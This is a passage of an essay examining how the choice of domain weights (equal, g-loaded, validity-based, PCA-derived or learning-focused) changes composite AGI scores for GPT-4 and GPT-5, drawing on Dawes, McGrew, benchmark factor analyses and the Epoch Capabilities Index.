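Wainer also pointed out that equal weights can do better than "ideal" ones on new data. Weights estimated from a sample partly reflect chance features of that sample, including a few unusual people, while equal weights don't depend on the sample.

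Dawes collected evidence from real decisions. These are correlations between predictions and outcomes in three of the studies:

| Outcome | Sample | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression weights, new data | Regression weights, original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
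| Later ratings by professors | 111 students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Equal weights predicted better than the average human judge in every comparison. They also predicted better than regression weights on new data in both student samples, but clearly worse in the much larger sample of patients. With enough data, estimating the weights can be worthwhile.

Dawes and a colleague also tried random weights, generating 10,000 sets by computer for each study. They fixed only whether each predictor counted for or against. On average, these weights also did better than the judges. Dawes concluded that people choose predictors well but combine them poorly. For an AGI score, this suggests that experts' time is better spent choosing the abilities than debating whether an ability deserves 8% or 12%.

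A formula shows how strong the effect is. Suppose that every pair of k abilities correlates at r across people. A total with weights aᵢ, which add up to 1, correlates with the equally weighted total at:

√[(r + (1 − r)/k) / (r + (1 − r) Σaᵢ²)]

Suppose ten abilities all correlate with one another at 0.5, and a designer gives five of them 15% of the weight each and the other five 5% each. The resulting total correlates at 0.99 with the equally weighted total. If a second designer swaps the two groups' weights, the two designers' totals still correlate at 0.96, so people who do well under one scheme nearly always do well under the other.

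### The same weights applied to GPT-5

Now apply those two schemes to GPT-5. Its five highest domain scores are 100, 100, 90, 70 and 60, which add up to 420. The five lowest are 40, 40, 40, 30 and 0, which add up to 150. The total is highest when the strong domains get 15% each:

0.15 × 420 + 0.05 × 150 = 70.5

It is lowest when the weak domains get 15% each:

0.05 × 420 + 0.15 × 150 = 43.5

If every weight is between 5% and 15%, GPT-5 can score anywhere from 43.5 to 70.5, depending on the weights chosen. The schemes that produce the lowest and highest scores differ by 27 points for GPT-5, even though they would rank people almost identically.

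The choice of weights has little effect on the total when the domain scores are close together. A system with domain scores of 52, 53, 54, 55, 56, 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 has an equally weighted total of 57, the same as GPT-5's, but within the same limits on the weights its total can range only from 55.5 to 58.5. Positive correlations between abilities give people profiles much closer to this one than to GPT-5's, so the choice of weights matters less for people.

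The classic defence of equal weights also concerns ranking. When critics objected to judging weights by correlations, Dawes replied that most social decisions involve picking the best from a set of options. A university with 20 places needs the best 20 applicants, and a correlation is a good guide to whether a weighting scheme will find them. But people use an AGI score of 57 as an absolute measure. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, say that their scores quantify the gap remaining before AGI. A change of weights can move that gap from 30 points to 56 without changing the ranking.

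Dawes's method also requires standardising the components so that each has the same spread. Without this step, he says, adding exam scores to grade averages would be nonsensical. The AGI Score's domain scores can't be standardised this way because there is no agreed population of AI systems in which to measure the spread. Although the domains are weighted equally, they can differ in how much they influence the total. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by 70 percentage points in reasoning and 10 in general knowledge, so reasoning contributes seven times as much to the difference between their totals.

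The range from 43.5 to 70.5 is a worst case, since a designer would have to shift every weight in the direction that helps or hurts GPT-5. A statistics blog post that borrows Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, suggests the milder alternative of starting with equal weights and letting each vary with a standard deviation of perhaps 20%. For the AGI Score, most weights would then fall between 8% and 12%. If they varied independently, GPT-5 would score between about 53 and 61 in 95% of cases. A careful designer with no interest in the result would probably choose weights that give a score in that range.

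As with regrouping, no set of positive weights can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, but the size of the gain depends on the weights. If each weight is between 5% and 15%, GPT-4 can score from 15.5 to 38.5, and the gain, which is 30 points under equal weights, can range from 18 to 42.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 weighted by *g*

Data that McGrew published make it possible to calculate a *g*-weighted AGI score. His analysis of 46 Woodcock–Johnson III tests includes several tests for nearly every domain. This table averages their *g*-loadings and turns the averages into weights with the simple formula:

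| AGI Score domain | Number of tests | Average *g*-loading | Weight | GPT-4's domain score | GPT-5's domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 5 | 0.76 | 12.6% | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 0.68 | 11.3% | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 0.62 | 10.2% | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 4 | 0.73 | 12.0% | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 5 | 0.66 | 11.0% | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 3 | 0.70 | 11.5% | 0 | 0 |
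| Long-term memory retrieval | 2 | 0.49 | 8.0% | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 5 | 0.41 | 6.8% | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 5 | 0.56 | 9.2% | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 4 | 0.45 | 7.4% | 30 | 30 |
| Weighted total | 46 | | 100% | 29 | 59 |

The totals are only 2 points higher than the published 27 and 57, partly because the weights are fairly similar and some of the changes offset each other. General knowledge, where GPT-5 does well, gains weight, but so does long-term storage, where it scores zero.

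The calculation depends on several assumptions. It assigns each test to the CHC ability that the test's publisher chose, and uses the plain average of the tests' loadings as the loading for the whole domain. Comprehension-knowledge stands in for all general knowledge, and processing speed for all speed, because none of the 46 tests measures simple reaction time. Parts of the AGI Score with no counterpart in the battery, such as image generation and avoiding hallucinations, get the weight of their domain. The loadings come from Americans aged 14 to 19 and might differ for adults.

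The choice of formula affects the scores more than most of these assumptions do. With the same average loadings, the regression formula gives scores of 31 for GPT-4 and 62 for GPT-5.

McGrew also reports loadings for some of the broad abilities, which are higher because they exclude what is specific to each test. They are 0.89 for knowledge, 0.88 for both literacy and mathematics, 0.85 for working memory, and 0.83 for both reasoning and long-term storage. With an assumed loading of 0.5 for each of the other four domains, GPT-5 scores 60.5 under the simple formula and 69 under the regression formula. The 69 is probably too high, since real tests never measure an ability so purely. Even so, a designer could honestly describe either 59 or 69 as GPT-5's *g*-weighted score.

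A more radical version would use only reasoning. The Swedish psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson has argued that fluid reasoning and *g* are identical or nearly identical. On that view, the best single indicator of general intelligence is the reasoning domain, where GPT-4 scored 0 and GPT-5 scored 70. McGrew's data don't support this view, because four other abilities had higher *g*-loadings than reasoning.

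### What a *g*-loading leaves out

A *g*-loading describes differences between people, so it does not show how much a mind needs the ability. In McGrew's data, a verbal test has the highest loading (0.86). The lowest (0.25) is for visual closure, a test in which people identify an object from an incomplete picture. Under *g*-weights, the verbal test would count more than three times as much. But a person with a large vocabulary who could not recognise partly hidden objects would still have trouble finding a cup in a crowded sink.

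Carroll, the leading advocate of *g* among the founders of CHC theory, did not think an ability's *g*-loading should determine its importance. McGrew recounts that Carroll considered many special abilities "worthy of measurement, whatever their relation to general intelligence might be". Carroll even allowed that *g* might be a mathematical artefact.

The tests with the highest loadings also tend to measure acquired knowledge. McGrew notes this pattern in his own results and in Carroll's 2003 analysis of 29 tests, where loadings ranged from 0.28 to 0.78. In teenagers with similar schooling, a large vocabulary is a good sign of general ability because they had to learn each word from limited experience. A language model learns its vocabulary from far more text than any person could read. Using human *g*-loadings for AI therefore gives extra credit for knowledge, even though knowledge is a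 weaker sign of general ability in AI than in people.

Network analysis of the same battery would produce different weights. McGrew built a network from the results of 670 people, in which each link is the correlation between two abilities after removing what they share with all the others. Reasoning was the most central ability, measured by the overall strength of its links, followed by working memory and processing speed. Speed has the second-lowest average *g*-loading in the table above, so a designer who weighted abilities by centrality would rank it higher than one who weighted them by *g*-loading.

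Centrality might appeal to someone who accepts mutualism, the view that abilities help one another grow. But McGrew stresses that the network is descriptive. A link between speed and retrieval, for example, could mean that speed helps retrieval, that retrieval helps speed, or that both depend on something else.

### Choosing an outcome to predict

Validity weights avoid these arguments about *g*, but the designer has to say what the score should predict. McGrew's networks show how much this matters. He built one with reading as an outcome and another with mathematics. These are the direct links of at least 0.10 between each outcome and the other abilities:

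| Ability | Link with reading | Link with mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | None |
| Speed | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Auditory processing | 0.14 | None |

The links, rescaled to add up to 1, can serve as a rough substitute for the weights that R⁻¹r would produce. With the reading weights, GPT-4 scores 35 and GPT-5 scores 65, an apparent gain of 30 points. With the mathematics weights, they score 26 and 69, an apparent gain of 43 points.

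The link between reasoning and mathematics is strong partly because of the reasoning tests used. McGrew points out that two of his three reasoning tests involve number series or a miniature system of mathematical logic. A different set of reasoning tests might well have produced a weaker link.

Both sets of weights also leave out long-term storage, so GPT-5's zero in that domain does not lower its score. This is clearly wrong as a judgement of what a mind needs, since nobody could learn to read without lasting memory. Memory gets no weight because, among these young people, differences in memory add little to the prediction once the other abilities are known. Using job performance as the outcome has the same problem, because almost all employees can remember yesterday's instructions.

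There is also no neutral outcome to predict. An employer might be most interested in productivity, a school in how well a system teaches, and a government in its potential for harm. Each outcome would produce different weights, and no amount of data can show which one an AGI score ought to predict.

Dawes describes a case in which two researchers separated the factual questions from the question of values. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the new bullets caused worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to defend a particular bullet. The researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked the experts only to rate bullets on those qualities, which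 were stopping effectiveness, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders.

The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. These weights led to a bullet that was better than the standard one at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause injury, and the city adopted it. The compromise was acceptable to everyone, but it wasn't neutral, because the two kinds of risk turned out to be almost perfectly correlated and avoiding harm in effect received about two thirds of the weight.

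Equal weights in the AGI Score involve value judgements too. GPT-5's total would rise by 7 points if its speed score went from 30% to 100%, or if its long-term storage score went from 0% to 70%. The first improvement would mostly make it quicker at simple tasks, while the second would let it learn from its work over weeks. A designer who weights the domains equally is treating these improvements as equally valuable, whether or not they intended to.

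Aguilera Briones argues that a definition of AGI should come with information about who wrote it, what they stand to gain and who has the authority to revise it. Weights should come with the same information, particularly because a company could pick defensible ones that favour its own model. Equal weights are easier to trust in this respect because, once the domains are fixed, nobody can adjust the weights to suit a particular result.

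### Full marks under any weights

None of this affects a system that scores 100% in every domain. Because the weights add up to 1, its total is:

S = Σ (wᵢ × 100) = 100 × Σ wᵢ = 100

If every weight is positive, a system can total 100 only by scoring 100 in every domain, because no domain score can exceed 100 to make up for a shortfall elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a total of 100 as AGI, so their definition depends on the domains and pass marks but not on the weights. The weights do affect partial scores and claims based on those scores, such as how far AI has come since 2023.

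Validity weights can break this rule, because some may be zero or negative. Suppose two tests have validities of 0.5 and 0.2 and correlate at 0.5. The two-test formula gives the second test a weight of (0.2 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about −0.07. Negative weights can improve a prediction, but in an AGI score they would let a system raise its total by getting worse at something.

Weights, like groupings, can affect whether a system meets any threshold below 100. A system that scored zero on long-term storage and full marks on everything else would total 95 if storage had a weight of 5% and 85 if the weight were 15%. A contract that defined AGI as a score of at least 90 would count the system as AGI only with the 5% weight.

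## Deriving weights from the test results of language models

Human *g*-loadings are a doubtful guide to machines, but designers could calculate loadings from AI models' test results instead. They would collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks, look for factors in the correlations between benchmarks, and give the most weight to the benchmarks with the highest loadings. There have been enough language models to try this since about 2023. Most researchers who tried it wanted to describe or predict what models can do, not to build an AGI score, but their results show what weights the method would produce.

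### A calculation with five models

Suppose five models take four tests. The scores are invented:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Vision | Lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 90 | 0 |

The analyst first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation. Memory has a standard deviation of zero, so the analyst has to drop it. The analyst then correlates the other three tests. Mathematics and coding correlate at 0.7, and vision correlates with each of them at 0.3.

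The third step is often principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. One way to find it is to start with equal weights and keep updating them. Each test's new weight is its old weight plus the other tests' old weights, each multiplied by the correlation between the two tests. After several rounds the proportions stop changing, in this case at 3 : 3 : 2. One more round gives:

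- Mathematics: 3 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.7
- Coding: 0.7 × 3 + 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.7
- Vision: 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 2 = 3.8

Every weight has grown by a factor of 1.9, so their proportions are unchanged. That factor is also the variance the component explains. Three standardised tests have a total variance of 3, so the component explains 1.9/3, or 63%, of it.

The weights, rescaled to add up to 100%, are 37.5% for mathematics, 37.5% for coding and 25% for vision. Model E's total is 79. An equal average of all four tests would be 60, because it would include the model's zero for memory.

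Unlike PCA, factor analysis is meant to explain only the variation that tests share, so percentages from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

### How many factors researchers have found

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in models' results on a varied set of language tasks. Comprehension explained 33% of the variation, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) 31%, and reasoning 17%. Training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling, which suggests that these abilities don't always improve together. Burnell later led the work on DeepMind's Cognitive Framework.

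The names describe the factors only roughly. A test of social bias had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, and one test of deductive reasoning loaded slightly more on comprehension. The statistical fit was also poor, as expected with only 29 models, although a second method designed for small samples produced much the same groups.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started from CHC theory instead, choosing 12 tests to represent four broad abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Scores on the tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor explained 66% of the variation. But the results did not support four separate abilities. Beyond the general factor, the researchers found only one group factor, which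 combined knowledge with reading and writing.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) aimed to predict how models would do on harder tasks. The first principal component of the models' benchmark scores was close to an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three explained about 97% of the variation in scores. Ruan and colleagues used them to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models.

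In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which abilities influence others. From the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks, they inferred that general problem solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning. If that is right, the designer of a weighting scheme might give extra weight to general problem solving. However, they inferred the direction of influence from a statistical model of existing scores, not from experiments that changed one ability and measured the others.

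In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research organisation Epoch AI analysed a broader collection of benchmarks, including vision and computer use. The first component explained about half the variation in scores. The second, "Claudiness", was only borderline significant. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and they were good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

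Four analyses from 2026 also found a dominant first factor:

- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used an unusually large sample of open models and 19 reasoning and language tasks.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten widely cited benchmarks, all of which loaded above 0.76 on a single factor.
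- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed the first component over time.
- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure something distinct. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and the rules for testing them in advance.

This table gives the size of each sample and the share of variation in the largest factor or component:

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Largest share |
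|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, three factors | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | PCA | Nearly 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Factor analysis | 72% of shared variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | PCA | 79% |

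The 33% figure looks like an exception mainly because Burnell et al. rotated the factor solution, which spreads the tasks' shared variance across three correlated factors. The tasks still correlated at 0.56 on average.

Researchers agree much less about what lies below the general factor. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends on the rule for keeping them as well as on the data, and cites a 2026 study that kept eight. According to an *ADELE technical blog*, these conflicting results suggest that the method's preconditions are not met. Psychologists spent decades building test batteries that cover most of human intelligence, but AI researchers have no equivalent.

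### Comparison with CHC abilities

The factors only partly resemble CHC broad abilities. Comprehension overlaps with reading and writing, and the reasoning factor combines fluid reasoning with mathematics. Language modelling and instruction following have no CHC counterpart. Programming would probably come under specialised knowledge.

Knowledge and literacy, which merge in the test results of language models, are also closely related in people. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two abilities correlated at 0.91. A designer who wanted to count them as one domain could therefore point to evidence from both people and language models.

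None of these analyses found factors for lasting memory, hearing or speed. This is weak evidence about how machines work, because the tests hardly covered those abilities. Ilić and Gignac note that their source had no tests of visual processing, short-term memory or processing speed.

This limitation would greatly affect an AGI score. The 12 tests correspond to four of the AGI Score's ten domains, in which GPT-5 scored 70%, 100%, 100% and 90%. Any positive weights on those four, and zero weight on the other six, would give GPT-5 a total between 70% and 100%. Equal weights on the four would give it 90%, compared with its published score of 57%.

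### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known score that takes its weights from model results is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It addresses a practical problem that PCA handles badly, which is that few models have taken the same benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They estimate one capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, all at the same time:

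score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, with σ(0) = 50%. On the paper's original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 2, the expected score is 50% for GPT-4 and σ(2 × 1.05), or 89%, for GPT-5.

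Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks.

Nobody sets the weights in this index, but the formula implies them. With the difficulties and slopes held fixed, the effect of one extra percentage point on a model's estimated capability is proportional to:

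α × s × (1 − s)

where s is the score that the formula predicts. For two benchmarks with the same slope, an extra point at 50% therefore counts about 13 times as much as an extra point at 98%. The weights also differ between models, because a benchmark that is nearly finished for a strong model may be the most informative one for a weak model.

The current index requires at least four benchmark results per model. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. On 17 November, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

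The leading models were thus further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 was above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a score of 174 does not show how close a model is to AGI, because the scale has no maximum and no human reference point. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* replies that the intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ.

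The index does predict an outside measure, a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people if the model can complete it about half the time. Ho and colleagues found that models' capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of their time horizons. Most single benchmarks with enough data explained less.

The single number also leaves out some specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

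### Size, release date and effort

A general factor may appear among models for reasons that have little to do with a general ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything.

Kearns tested this by predicting each language model's scores from its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), then correlating the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained part of the pattern, but a substantial part remained. Kearns's own solution is a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn determine the scores. It predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis better than principal components did.

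Developers no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release dates explained about half the variation in the general factor. Removing this trend cut the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was large enough that the share may not have fallen at all. When Krakauer removed the trend from the results of 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%.

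These corrections can remove real improvements in ability, because part of the trend comes from later models also having better data and training methods. Whether to remove the trend depends on the comparison. A score for tracking progress since 2023 should include it, but the differences that remain after removing it are more useful to a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month.

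Another possibility is that companies work on everything at once. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations of the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on many tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

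The "Claudiness" component slightly favours the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no company had trained for. If scores on it followed the general component, that would support the deep explanation. But such a benchmark is hard for outsiders to identify, because they don't know what the models saw in training.

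Models from the same family complicate this analysis because they are not independent cases. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Adding more sizes of one model therefore strengthens the general factor without adding much independent evidence.

The usual remedy is to remove near-copies. Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 and got similar results from two larger samples. When Zhu kept only one version of each model, the first factor's share rose to 90%. Jin and colleagues instead adjusted for the base model each model came from. The general factor is therefore not just a product of near-copies, although even unrelated companies train their models on much of the same text.

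### Tests that every model fails or passes

In the five-model example, memory got no weight because every model scored zero. The same problem would arise with the AGI Score's results. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero in long-term storage, 40% in retrieval and 30% in speed, while GPT-5 scored higher in the other seven domains. With only two models, any two domains that changed in the same direction correlate perfectly, so PCA would give those seven equal weight and leave the other three out. GPT-4's total would rise from 27 to 29 and GPT-5's from 57 to 71.

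The 14 extra points for GPT-5 come from ignoring its weakest abilities. A real analysis would need far more than two models, but a larger sample would have the same problem if every model in it failed the storage tests. The ECI would have it too. If every model scored zero on a memory benchmark, the formula could fit those results by assigning the benchmark an extremely high difficulty, and the zeros would barely affect any model's estimated capability.

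The first success in memory can then change the weights abruptly, and memory's new weight depends on which company's model succeeds first. If model E, the best of the five, scored 100 in memory while the others still scored zero, memory would correlate at 0.71 with each of the other tests. PCA would give it 29% of the total weight, more than any other test. If model A scored 100 instead, memory would correlate negatively with the other tests and get a negative weight, so A's improvement in memory would lower its total.

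If every new model gets full marks in mathematics, their scores no longer differ and mathematics loses its weight, just as it would if every model failed. That may suit a leaderboard, which is meant to separate the top models, but it doesn't suit a definition of AGI, because a system that lost its mathematical ability would still be missing something important.

Supporters of the method could set a minimum weight for every domain, which works, but a person has to choose the minimum. They could also include experimental systems that have lasting memory. This creates some variation in memory scores, but the resulting weight still depends on how good those systems happen to be at everything else.

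### Duplicate benchmarks and new generations

Adding a benchmark that resembles an existing one changes the weights too. If the five-model example included a second coding test, and every model got the same score on it as on the first, coding's share of the weight would rise from 37.5% to 59%. The first component would also appear stronger, explaining 69% of the variation instead of 63%.

Real collections of tests contain near-duplicates. Three of the 12 scores that Ilić and Gignac analysed were combinations of knowledge tests, and these three correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99. Two history tests correlated at 0.97. AI companies publish many coding and mathematics benchmarks but very few tests of whether a model remembers last week's conversation, so a score built from the available tests will mostly reflect the companies' interests.

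A designer could first average the benchmark scores within each domain, so that ten coding tests together count no more than one memory test. But to do that, the designer would have to choose a taxonomy of domains, and using the data was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

The evidence that loadings change with each generation is mixed. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when the first reasoning models appeared. The later group contained just four models, far too few to establish a decline. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still had a dominant first component, though on different benchmarks.

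The direction of the component was steadier than its strength. As Krakauer added models in order of release, the weights on four benchmarks hardly changed. With a fifth benchmark, on advanced science, adding DeepSeek V3 noticeably shifted them. Minor components are much less stable. *BenchScope* (2026) found that only the first two components of a large coding benchmark reappeared when the researchers split the models into different groups.

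The set of benchmarks changes as well. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* announced that seven added benchmarks would feed into the ECI. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new data arrive, so an old model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Fixing the benchmarks and weights for a few years would prevent this, but the tests would soon become too easy. A compromise is to publish each version separately and recalculate older models' scores under the new one.

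Weights derived from the first principal component may be close to equal weighting. In Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, the raw weights ranged only from 0.44 to 0.46, so each benchmark got about a fifth of the total. PCA tends to produce similar weights when all the tests correlate strongly with one another.

Zhu also compared ways of predicting a model's score on each of four professional and agentic benchmarks from its scores on the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, but this improvement disappeared with some prediction methods. The first of the three rotated factors explained only 11% when used alone. Using that factor's loadings as weights would therefore have predicted the four scores far less accurately than using equal weights.

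### The general factor and general intelligence

A strong general factor justifies using one number to compare the models in the sample on the kinds of test they took, and makes that number useful for guessing results on similar tests. Ilić and Gignac likewise say that a reliable general factor would justify calculating an overall score.

These results also suggest a different meaning for AGI. In people, general intelligence is a pattern of correlations that appears at every level of ability, so a group of quite weak models could show it too. This is consistent with how psychologists use the term, but it separates generality from competence. If every model in a group doubled its score on every test, the correlations would stay the same. Ilić and Gignac nevertheless call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than AGI. Their tests covered no spatial abilities, and they leave open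 whether language models show intelligence or only learned achievement, which researchers still dispute.

A strong factor can also emerge from a narrow set of tests. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component explained 95% of the variation among ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. This share is larger than in any of the broader analyses, but it would be wrong to conclude that those models had more general intelligence.

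A weak general factor is not evidence against general intelligence. Suppose ten companies each built a system that got full marks on every test in the AGI Score. The scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations and no general factor, even though Hendrycks and colleagues would count all ten systems as AGI.

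## Giving more weight to the ability to learn

Several theories of intelligence treat learning as the most important ability because someone who learns quickly can pick up almost any other skill in time. Even people who know a great deal may struggle with anything new. These theories therefore suggest that an AGI score should give more weight to abilities that produce other abilities than to stored knowledge.

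### Investment theory

Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into fluid ability (reasoning) and crystallised ability (acquired knowledge). His investment theory holds that children develop crystallised ability by applying their fluid ability to whatever their schools, families and interests offer. A child who reasons poorly will learn less from the same activities, and two equally bright children can end up knowing very different things because one spent her evenings on chess and the other on Latin.

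Cattell's theory is a reason to weight reasoning above knowledge, but not all the evidence supports it. If he was right, people with higher fluid ability should gain knowledge faster. In *The Getting of Wisdom* (2013), Christensen, Batterham and Mackinnon tested this in adults and concluded that fluid intelligence did not drive the acquisition of knowledge. Cattell's account is mostly about childhood and schooling, so a result in adults doesn't refute it.

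Hendrycks and colleagues accept that reasoning tests strongly predict how people do on other cognitive tests. But they give reasoning the same 10% weight as every other domain because the same may not be true of AI systems. GPT-4's results support their caution. It scored 80% in general knowledge and zero in reasoning, so it can't have acquired its knowledge through the kind of reasoning that the AGI Score measures.

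### Definitions based on learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defined a system's intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He argued that developers can buy skill at any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. In simplified form, his formula averages this quantity over many tasks:

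value × difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what was built into the system, and experience is the practice it needed. Difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system practised on. Suppose two systems with the same priors both learn to win 90% of the time at an unfamiliar board game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10 million. They would get the same score on an ordinary test, but Chollet's formula rates the faster learner much higher.

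The formula still uses weights. Its value term is how much people care about skill at each task, and somebody has to choose those values.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited processing power and must handle new problems whenever they arrive, including unfamiliar kinds. A pocket calculator doesn't meet this definition, however fast it calculates, because it never adapts. In a 2025 overview of AGI research, Michael Timothy Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and he describes an AGI as an artificial scientist.

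Under these definitions, GPT-5's full marks in mathematics show skill but not necessarily intelligence. None of the definitions specifies what percentage of a total score should go to learning.

### GPT-5's total with a higher weight on learning

The AGI Score gives much more weight to what a system already knows than to its ability to learn. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics account for 30 points, and GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points there. Long-term memory storage accounts for 10 points and the adaptation subtest for 1, and GPT-5 earned none of these 11 points.

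Suppose a designer raises storage to 30% and scales the other nine domains down in proportion, from 90% to 70%. GPT-5's total becomes 57 × 70/90, or about 44. GPT-4's falls from 27 to 21. The table shows the effect of other weights, and what GPT-5 would have scored with full marks in storage:

| Weight of storage | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with full marks in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 67 |
| 20% | 51 | 71 |
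| 30% | 44 | 74 |
| 50% | 32 | 82 |

A higher weight makes today's systems look further from AGI and makes a breakthrough in memory look like a bigger step.

The result also depends on which ability the designer thinks the others develop from. A designer who follows investment theory would choose reasoning, where GPT-5 scored 70%. If reasoning gets the 30% weight instead of storage, GPT-5's total rises to 60. If the adaptation subtest gets 30%, the total falls to 40, but passing that card-sorting test would raise it to 70. Three designers who all wanted to reward learning could disagree about whether GPT-5 should score above or below 57.

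Storage is not ideal for this purpose because most of its tests measure recall. Only two of its ten points depend on whether the system changes its behaviour. One is for following a user's preferences without a reminder. The other is for learning a procedure, such as the steps for cleaning a dataset, and carrying it out a week later.

The blog post *Continual Learning* makes a similar distinction between storing experiences and learning from them. It gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A record of events would be enough to fix that, but to learn from the record, the robot would have to notice that the plants by the window dry out sooner and start watering them more often.

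DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, covers a wider range of learning than the AGI Score. Its learning faculty includes forming concepts, linking events that occur together, learning from rewards, copying others, practising a skill and picking up a language. The AGI Score has no test of learning by watching someone else, for example, so giving its existing tests more weight would not measure that ability.

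### Objections to the extra weight

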